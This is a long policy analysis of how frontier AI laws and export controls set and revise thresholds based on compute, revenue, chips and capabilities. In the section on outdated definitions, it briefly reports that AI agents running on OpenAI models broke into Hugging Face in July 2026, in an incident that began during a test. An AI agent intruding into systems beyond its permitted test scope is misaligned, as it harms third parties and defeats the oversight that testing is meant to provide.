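| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal bill, 2026) | 10^26 | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; heaviest duties above $5 billion and $10 billion | Same as SB 53, in slightly different words | A Commerce Department official, who reviews the lines at least every two years and can only raise them | In the House since July 2026; a sponsor is rewriting it |

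Illinois's threshold matches the one in the executive order, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out, although the state adopted it well over a year after the order was revoked.

The order was the only one of the six that let an agency raise or lower its threshold freely. It lasted less than 15 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made companies report every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 by Epoch AI's estimates, came out a month later, so probably no company released a model above the order's main threshold while the order was in force.

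### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. It would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

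The cost test would probably have decided most cases. Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which means $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so the same money would buy about 6 × 10^26 FLOP five years later. The amount of computation allowed under a fixed cost threshold therefore rises as hardware improves, but it does not fall as algorithms improve. A developer who learned to build an equally dangerous model for $10 million would not be covered by the law.

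Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether models should be regulated by their cost and number of computations or by the risks they pose. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering where it was used, whether it made critical decisions or whether it handled sensitive data. He called adaptability critical for a technology still in its infancy, but agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

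The governor's point about small models is the same as step 4 of the argument. It is a fair criticism of SB 1047, which had no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. His point about where people use a model is weaker, because a model that can help somebody make a pathogen is dangerous whether a hospital or a games company has deployed it.

The veto of SB 1047 is harder to defend on adaptability. The bill would have required a state agency to update the compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027, and no American frontier AI law enacted since contains as strong a power. The bill's cost test weakened that power, however. The agency could adjust the $100 million cost threshold only for inflation, so lowering the compute threshold would have achieved very little.

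Some people who want AI regulation came to think that SB 1047 had targeted a passing technical fashion. Leicht's *A Moving Target*, written just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, claims that it would already have been hard to classify frontier models using the bill's thresholds. Developers had moved much of their effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning and run-time compute. Leicht still supported transparency duties, partly because they help governments find out which technical approach developers are using.

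California's next law was close to that advice. A group of experts published the final version of a report Newsom had requested in June 2025. Wiener then rewrote a pending bill, SB 53, to match the report's strong emphasis on transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Assembly amended the bill on 5 September (California Legislature, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September, about three months after the rewrite and exactly a year after his veto.

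SB 53 kept the compute test that Newsom had criticized but changed the duties attached to it. According to AGORA's database copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), companies have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents, but they don't have to stop anything. A misplaced threshold does less harm in a law that only requires disclosure. Legislators conceded that the threshold might be misplaced, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

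SB 53 also defines training more broadly, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This includes post-training, which Heim and Koessler had advised regulators a year earlier to leave out. The definition does not cover run-time compute, so it addresses only part of Leicht's complaint.

### Why later laws added a revenue line

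SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers have to publish basic information and report critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are large frontier developers. They also have to publish their frontier AI framework, assess catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

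The Legislature explained in its findings that it wanted to watch the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A compute threshold alone cannot do that for long. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number of models above 10^26 at a handful in 2026, but Epoch AI projects more than 200 by 2030. As computation gets cheaper, a company of 50 people will be able to cross the threshold, and the revenue test keeps it from facing the heavier duties. Revenue is also easy to determine, because a company knows last year's figure before it begins a training run.

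New York adopted the same test after first trying a different one. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. As first signed, the act treated a developer as large if it had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered models trained to reproduce a frontier model's abilities (distillation) if the computing cost more than $5 million.

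Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It replaced the spending test with California's revenue line. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The definitions no longer mention distillation (New York State Senate, 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law*). The $5 million line, which lasted 14 weeks and never took effect, was the only provision in any of these texts aimed at cheap copies of powerful models, the case that worries people most in step 4. The amendment made the two states' laws more uniform, which companies value, and it shows that a state can revise a frontier AI law within months when companies and the governor want the same change.

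A revenue threshold excludes a laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing, however powerful its models are. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) only narrows this gap. Its revenue threshold for a large developer is just $50 million over three years, but the company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. Scott Franklin, a Florida congressman quoted in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, praised the spending test because it spares startups. A company with no revenue would still escape the heavier duties. So would one that earns several billion dollars and crosses 10^26 while spending less than $1 billion, although it would be a large developer under the state laws.

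A second federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has no compute threshold. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on the same day in July 2026, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost over $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. This combines SB 1047's cost test with a revenue test like SB 53's, but counts only revenue from the system itself. A newly released model would have no such revenue, so the department could not use the bill to shut it down while its behavior is still poorly understood.

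None of these tests resolves Newsom's objection about small, dangerous models, and the revenue threshold moves the law further from covering them. Defenders of the threshold can reply that a few rich companies still build the most capable systems, but that argument depends on changes in companies rather than in models.

### Who can move the American lines

Together, the three state laws provide for advice on definitions but grant no power to change the numerical thresholds. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour compute and revenue over tests of capability. The department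 must also align its advice with any federal definition that suits the purposes of the act.

From 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will issue reports recommending updates. It can make rules to carry out the act and may add reporting requirements, but the provision granting these powers does not mention the thresholds. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state's emergency management agency would do the same job from January 2029.

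By January 2029, the 10^26 FLOP threshold will be more than five years old. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 needs about a thirtieth of that today and will need about a three-hundredth by January 2029.

The FRONTIER Act would allow a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise its thresholds but not lower them, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The Under Secretary must set the thresholds where they best include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler explained, so the Under Secretary would have to consider evidence for a change that the bill forbids. Any increase would require public notice and comment and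 could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

The bill could also stop states from correcting the problem. As introduced, it would have barred them from imposing new substantive duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, released a summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes.

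Politicians can block thresholds as well as copy them. Utah's HB 286 used the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, and a House committee passed it without dissent in early 2026. The White House then wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

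Definitions without numerical thresholds can also become outdated. SB 53 requires a report when a developer loses control of a model, but only if this causes death or bodily injury, and New York and Illinois copied the wording. Nobody is known to have been hurt when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that clause would probably not have required a report. The FRONTIER Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, drops the injury condition. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began in a test.

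### Supercomputer exports and the MTOPS limits

From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers by MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Companies needed a licence to sell fast enough machines to certain countries. In 1991 officials defined a supercomputer as a machine that reached 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 they raised the figure to 1,500. In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups. The third had about 50 members, including China, India and Russia. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence, and military buyers could get computers of up to 2,000.

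| Announcement | Limit for the third group, in MTOPS | Months since the last change |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 (civilian buyers) | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (civilian buyers) | 45 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (civilian buyers) | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (all buyers) | 6 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 |
| April 2006 | A new unit replaces MTOPS | 51 |

Between October 1995 and January 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 16 months. Congress tried to slow these increases. After reports that American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, it passed a law in 1997 that made exporters notify the government before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group. The president could raise that level, but the change took effect only 180 days after he reported his reasons to Congress.

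Ordinary machines soon crossed the notification level. In 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement boasting that the American government had classified its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a weapon. In February 2000 Clinton announced that the notification level would rise to 12,500. The waiting period delayed the increase until August, when he announced that the level would have to rise again, to 28,000. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

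The waiting period caused less delay than the failure to start revisions. If the appropriate limit doubles every 16 months, a limit that arrives six months late is about 23% too low. After 1995, nobody raised the civilian limit for 45 months, which would leave it at about one-seventh of the appropriate level. Similarly, the Commission has had a fast procedure available for revising the EU's threshold but has not used it.

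In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the administration had raised the limits based on a study with little evidence about which foreign suppliers sold comparable machines, and had not properly assessed how the exports would affect national security. In December 2000 the GAO called the whole system ineffective, because a buyer who could not get one fast computer could link many slower ones into a cluster, and rating single machines in MTOPS did not prevent this. It recommended that Congress stop requiring officials to use MTOPS. In 2002 it again judged that the White House had not justified the latest increase in the limits.

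These criticisms are more compatible than they seem. Once shops around the world sold a machine, requiring an American licence only cost American companies sales, so officials raised the limit to keep up with the market, and analysts had little time to study what a country could do with computers at the new level. A limit that follows the market also stops restricting the capability it was set to control. By January 2002, a Chinese company could buy without a licence 27 times the computing speed that had worried officials in 1995.

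In April 2006 the Commerce Department changed the measure itself, replacing MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The new measure counts 64-bit floating-point operations per second and weights them by processor type. Vector processors, designed for long scientific calculations, count at 0.9 of their speed and ordinary processors at 0.3. The lower weight for ordinary processors kept clusters of common chips from reaching the limit too easily. Officials took more than five years after GAO's verdict to replace MTOPS, although they had revised it five times in the 30 months from July 1999 to January 2002.

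### Chip rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department set thresholds for individual AI chips sold to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip processes. The rule included link speed because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that must constantly share results. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

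Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 was legal to export and had the same processing speed as the A100. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in 2023. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s.

The department closed the gap on 17 October 2023, 12 months after the first rule. It dropped the link test and added performance density, the processing score divided by the area of the chip, to stop companies from getting around the rule by selling several small chips in place of a big one. A lower band of restrictions began at a processing score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. The H20 also read its memory faster than the H100, which suited it to running finished models, and the computing power used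 at run time was about to contribute much more to what models could do. The new threshold was better placed, but it still measured processing performance, which had mattered most a year earlier.

The department can revise export rules this quickly because it issues many of them as interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. No legislature has to vote, and there is no waiting period like the one from 1997. The same process also lets a government reverse its earlier decisions.

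| Date | Main change | Months since the last |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on processing and link speed | – |
| October 2023 | Link test dropped, density test added | 12 |
| December 2024 | Limits on the high-speed memory that AI chips use | 14 |
| January 2025 | Licence system for chip sales to most of the world, and for the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 1 |
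| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20 | 3 |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration withdraws the January system | 1 |
| July 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 after all | 2 |
| December 2025 | It agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 | 5 |
| November 2026 | Interim rule on renting chips in overseas data centres | 11 |

The median gap between changes to the chip export controls is four months. But only the October 2023 change revised the technical threshold set by the 2022 rule, and it took a year. Most of the faster changes were decisions about who should get a licence or whether to keep a previous administration's policy. The January 2025 system was due to apply from 15 May, but the Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it would end it.

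The H200 has a processing score of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800 and nearly seven times the score of the H20. The department could approve the chip without concluding that the threshold was out of date. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months before the administration agreed. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

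Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in data centres outside China, and the interim rule of 16 November 2026 addresses this practice. A chip threshold cannot stop it, because the hardware never enters China. The interim rule came four years after the first chip rule, a long delay given that the loophole needs no new chip design. A week later the department put Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, on its list of firms that need special permission to buy American technology.

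So agencies can revise a technical threshold within about a year, far faster than the EU has managed with its 10^25 threshold or the states with their 10^26 threshold. Nvidia adapted to each new threshold within a month or two, and in 2025 the politics reversed faster than either the agencies or Nvidia had moved. This record weakens step 3 as a claim about procedure and makes step 4 look worse. AI developers can also adapt to a compute threshold without needing a factory, by using distillation or more run-time compute.

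Congress may limit the department's discretion. Members of both parties want to attach chip limits to the annual defence bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Congress could act before the new members arrive in January. According to Lau and colleagues, one candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the top tier of chips or using them remotely. A statutory ban would be harder for a chip company to lobby away than a licence requirement. But the statute would have to define the most advanced chips, and if legislators used a fixed score, the department could no longer change it within a year, as it did after the A800.

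## Rules designed to be revised quickly

Step 4 of the argument, that a rule fails once its technical measure stops tracking capability, is true only if nobody changes the rule. Legislators can plan for change when they write it. Adaptive regulation means rules that include a procedure for reviewing and revising them as evidence arrives. American agencies have used it for decades to regulate air pollution, aircraft and medicines.

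*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) looked at 32 federal initiatives for revising existing rules and found that only five met its definition of planned adaptation. To qualify, officials had to commit in advance to reconsidering a rule from scratch and take steps to gather new evidence for that review. Some of the other initiatives changed rules without gathering new evidence first. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on how well its old rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that anyone had adjusted as a result.

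### Power delegated to an agency

The simplest design lets officials set the number. McCray and colleagues suggested studying the Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee meets eight times a year and can change the rate at each meeting without a vote in Congress. Congress set the goals, chiefly stable prices and high employment, and those goals have stayed in place through hundreds of changes in the rate.

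AI regulators have similar powers to revise rules quickly, but they lack a comparable goal to guide the revisions. The Commerce Department has changed its chip limits within a year, while the European Commission has not used its power to change the 10^25 threshold. Even when the law lets an agency act quickly, it cannot tell which way to move a compute threshold until it decides whether to track the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger.

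Erben and colleagues tentatively preferred a permanent expert body to periodic reviews, because its staff would follow trends between reviews and build up knowledge. They admitted that companies might face unexpected assessments. A company could also time its disclosures to influence the threshold, announcing a result it never meant to release.

### Thresholds that move by formula

A formula can update a threshold without anyone having to decide on the change. Erben and colleagues' version would set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Suppose that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a company whose model took 8 × 10^25 would have the heavier duties. If a rival then trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the first company's heavier duties would end, even though its model would be as dangerous as before.

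This formula can only raise the threshold, because the record for the largest run never falls. If companies started building their best models with less compute, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5, the threshold would stay at a tenth of the old peak, and in time the best models could drop below it. Erben and colleagues considered this the design's most serious fault, because the threshold may not reflect gains in algorithmic efficiency.

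A formula could instead lower the threshold each year by the estimated gain in efficiency, but estimates of that gain range from about 2.5-fold to sixfold a year. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^25 would be 6.4 × 10^23 at the low rate and 4.6 × 10^22 at the high one, a 14-fold difference. Legislators would have to pick a rate, and any error would compound until somebody corrected it, even though the formula was meant to avoid the need for such corrections.

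### Review dates and expiry clauses

A fixed review date makes officials look at a rule even when nobody is pressing them to. The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) counted at least 20 American statutes that require review at fixed intervals, and at least 20 that call for it "periodically" or "from time to time". Every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of old rules, but progress has been slow, according to *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021). *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021), a draft report for a federal advisory body, describes what came of several of these calls.

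| Promise | Interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 5 years | Often late, and lawsuits forced several reviews; many standards changed (McCray and colleagues) |
| Limits on toxic air pollutants, EPA | 8 years | Often late; a 1998 standard for paper mills got its revision in 2012 (Bennear and Wiener) |
| Every rule of the Department of Transportation | 10 years | Staff shortages sometimes prevented it (Bennear and Wiener) |
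| Workplace safety rules that weigh on small firms | 10 years | In 2021 the agency was still working through first reviews and had not begun a second for any rule (Bennear and Wiener) |
| The Farm Bill, which Congress must renew | 5 years | Often 6 or 7 (Bennear and Wiener) |
| Six agency policy statements promising regular reviews | 2, 3 or 5 years | No sign that any agency carried them out (McCray and colleagues) |

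Agencies were more likely to carry out a review when a statute required it and set the interval. This finding supports the yearly date in the American state laws over the EU's "when necessary", although the states' reviews produce only advice.

The air quality programme did more than any other on the list, even though it missed its deadlines. Congress added the five-year review in 1977, late in reconciling the House and Senate bills. Agency staff summarize the research on a pollutant, an outside scientific committee checks the summary, and officials then decide whether to change the standard. For airborne particles, the reviews changed which particles were regulated as well as the limit. Officials first limited all suspended particles, which meant mostly visible smoke. When studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, they switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those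 under 2.5. A compute threshold may eventually need a similar change in what it measures, because raising or lowering it does not address abilities that come from post-training or run-time compute.

The EPA also reduced delays in its reviews by changing how it staffed them. Until about 2006, it pulled staff off other projects for each review and rushed to meet the deadline. It then set up a standing group that follows the science continuously, and staff told Bennear and Wiener that this had made the reviews more effective.

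An agency can also meet a review deadline but do the review badly. Andrew Wheeler, who ran the EPA under President Trump, stopped using panels of outside experts in its reviews of air quality standards, saying he wanted to finish on time, according to E&E News' *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA*. In December 2020 the agency finished reviewing its particle and ozone standards and left both unchanged. Critics said the shortened procedure had compromised the science, and in 2021, under a new president, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act Issues in the 117th Congress*.

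None of these cycles would suit AI. The intervals in Bennear and Wiener's sample of American statutes ran from one year to eight. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls 243-fold in five years and more than 6,000-fold in eight. Bennear and Wiener proposed more frequent reviews where conditions change faster and less frequent ones where each review costs more, and they noted that laws seldom give a reason for the interval they set. Erben and colleagues suggested reviewing the compute threshold twice a year, which would limit the drift between reviews to a factor of about 1.7. Reviewing that one number is a much smaller job than reviewing the medical evidence on ozone. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposed quarterly or half-yearly reviews of the rules that public bodies apply to their own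 use of AI, but did not test the idea.

Events can also trigger a review. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes, with no fixed schedule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses aircraft, lets companies request exemptions from its rules, and many requests for the same exemption suggest to its staff that a rule is out of date, as happened with drones. The EU could use developers' submissions in the same way. If many developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP persuaded the Commission that their models posed no systemic risk, that would be good evidence that the threshold was too low. Such evidence would not help find dangerous models below the threshold, because their developers have no reason to contact the Commission.

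An expiry clause goes further than a review date, because the rule lapses if nobody renews it. In January 2021, the outgoing Trump administration's health department put an expiry date on most of its roughly 18,000 regulations. Each would end unless the department reviewed it within ten years, with a five-year grace period for old ones. The department estimated that it would have to do about 3,440 assessments in the first five years, or almost three every working day. Opponents sued in March, and nine days later the new administration postponed the rule by a year. Bennear and Wiener thought an expiry date was perhaps too strong an incentive, since people could lose rules they relied on merely because officials had fallen behind.

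For AI, the bigger problem is that opponents of a rule gain from delay. When a compute threshold expires, the companies above it have no duties, so anyone who wants the law gone only has to prevent a vote. In 2013, a fisheries agency avoided this problem by removing the expiry date from a speed limit that protects right whales from ships and promising a review within five years instead.

### Codes written with industry

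Legislators can put broad duties in the law and let a code supply the details. Fire safety in the United States has worked this way for more than a century. A private association publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years, and states then adopt it into law. Some states are an edition or two behind, so their laws lag the code even though it is revised on schedule.

Companies sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models voluntarily, so each revision would let them reconsider whether to sign. Drafters who want to keep Google and OpenAI as signatories have a reason not to add anything burdensome. In the fire safety case, that bargaining ends when the state adopts the code, because builders can no longer opt out. The EU's equivalent would be harmonised standards, which the Commission has not yet requested for these models.

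### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a tested level of ability above which a developer must add safeguards. It seems to avoid the problem with compute thresholds. If the threshold is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, it applies whether a model gained that ability through an enormous training run, clever post-training or imitation of another company's model. Better algorithms let more models reach the threshold without changing where it is set.

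In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared thresholds based on compute, risk and capability. They would use compute only as a first filter. In theory, the best trigger for safeguards is a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. American aviation, for example, limits the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model with anything like that precision, so Koessler and colleagues advised companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk thresholds to help set them.

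A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, for instance how far a model may raise the chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon. It then maps the routes from a model's abilities to that harm and works out which level of ability would push the risk past the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company can later revise the threshold and justify the change. If vaccines or screening of DNA orders improve, for example, the same limit on risk allows a higher threshold. The main weakness is the risk estimate, since a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low one.

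### How long capability tests last

A capability threshold depends on a test, and several of the best-known tests of AI have worn out quickly.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, with 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 it issued a corrected set of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The test had lasted about 14 months and contained errors for most of that time.

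OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024 and stopped using it about 18 months later, in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes scores too high. OpenAI also checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, which makes scores too low. The second fault is worse for a safety threshold, because a model that scores too low would get fewer safeguards than it needs.

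METR's measure reached its limit fastest. METR published its revised tasks at the end of January 2026, and by May the strongest model it had tested had reached their 16-hour limit. A regulator could still use the tasks to enforce an eight-hour threshold but not a forty-hour one.

These tests cover mathematics and software, so they are only a rough guide to how long tests for weapons or hacking will last. But they became outdated faster than the compute threshold they might replace. If efficiency triples each year, a compute threshold takes 25 months to drift by a factor of ten.

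When a capability test becomes too easy, people notice because scores bunch up near 100%. An outdated compute threshold is harder to spot because it still sorts models into two groups after the distinction has stopped meaning much. Companies usually show that a model is safe by showing that it fails at the tasks leading up to a dangerous ability. Once models pass all of those tasks, the evidence of safety is gone, but there is still no proof of danger. A rule remains strict if it treats such a model as dangerous until someone builds a harder test. If it instead requires proof that the model has crossed the capability threshold, it stops working just as models become most capable.

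A law should probably describe the ability and leave the choice of test to guidance that officials can replace every few months. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, similarly defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed amount of compute, and says that the boundary moves with the tools and permissions a model has. That definition will not go out of date, but a small company could not use it to find out whether a rule applied to its next model, whereas a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would require only simple arithmetic.

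### Anthropic and the pause commitment

Capability thresholds are used mainly in companies' safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which risks would be intolerable without safeguards. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published the year before, Anthropic had matched capability levels to safety measures and pledged to pause development if the measures were inadequate.

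Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, without that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Transformer covered the change under the title *The end of voluntary pauses*. There is a case for the change, because a company that pauses alone puts itself at a serious disadvantage and may protect nobody if a less careful rival reaches the same ability a few weeks later.

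Step 4 does not explain this change, because Anthropic removed a consequence of crossing a threshold, which is different from finding that the threshold no longer measured anything. It did so about two and a half years after the first version, without a vote, a consultation or a court. A rule that is easy to update is just as easy to weaken. A framework also binds least when competition is fiercest, which is when a pause would matter most. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators were the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Anthropic's decision illustrates why.

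Legislators can make a rule harder to weaken while still allowing revisions. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that weakens its promises has to do so publicly. A law could also make rules slower to loosen than to tighten by requiring a waiting period before loosening, as Congress did for computer export controls in 1997.

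### Certainty, discretion and expertise

Companies and courts value stable rules. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) says that the rule of law depends partly on enough stability for people to plan, and cites the law professor Aaron Nielson's view that some rigidity in regulation is good. McCray and colleagues asked whether it is fair for an agency to force someone to comply with a rule that it may soon soften. They also guessed that many firms would rather put up with a bad rule than a changing one, which would explain why business has never lobbied hard for planned reviews.

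Companies need more stable rules when their investments last longer. A paper mill installs equipment that has to run for decades, so its owner can reasonably worry about a new standard every five years. Erben and colleagues estimated that a large training run takes two to six months. If regulators announced changes one review before they took effect and applied them only to runs that had not started, hardly any developer would face new rules partway through a run. Erben and colleagues also proposed publishing a non-binding forecast range for future thresholds and setting a minimum time between changes, with an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. Data centres take longer to build and pay off, but a threshold affects the paperwork and testing for a model much more than the value of the data centre.

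The objection about discretion is harder to answer. Officials who can change a rule quickly can also change it for a friend or a president. Wheeler's EPA and the reversals over Nvidia's chips both show how much a policy can change when few people have to agree.

The five programmes that passed McCray and colleagues' test share a partial answer, which is to separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who change the rule. In air safety, this separation came after cargo doors on DC-10 airliners failed in flight in 1974. Critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of having resisted the safety board's recommendations, and Congress made the board independent the following year. The board cannot order anyone to act, but it publishes its findings, and the authorities have carried out more than 80% of its 10,000 or more recommendations. The regulator did not ask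 for such an arrangement in any of the well-known cases. Congress imposed both the air quality reviews and the board's independence, and an AI regulator would probably need to have a similar arrangement imposed on it.

Revising rules often also requires people who can do the work, and governments may not have them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Frequent revision therefore seems poorly suited to governments that already have trouble evaluating the models.

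McCray and colleagues would reply that governments learn by revising their rules. When a decision is final, there is little reason to fund research on whether it was right. Once the particle standard had a review date, Congress gave the EPA more research money than the agency had requested, and scientists planned a ten-year programme on the gaps that the next reviews would have to fill. A twice-yearly review of AI thresholds would create similar demand for better tests and better estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

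Regular revision requires continued funding, though. Until 1995 the National Institutes of Health provided core funding for American scientists to update the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and minerals, which they did about every five years in earlier decades. After that funding ended, each update needed its own sponsors, and the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine.

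## Rules tied to things that change slowly

Legislators could avoid many revisions by tying a rule to something that changes more slowly than models and training methods. Writers have proposed tying rules to companies, chips, forbidden purposes, numbers of users, and liability for harm.

### Companies

Entity-based regulation applies to companies based on their size or activity, whatever the technical features of their models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for using it in AI. The paper's sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

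Ball and Ramakrishnan compared drug regulation with bank regulation. A pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs one by one. A lapse in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought AI developers were more like banks, because developers keep changing their models and many of the risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might also run dozens of small models together, each far below any compute threshold.

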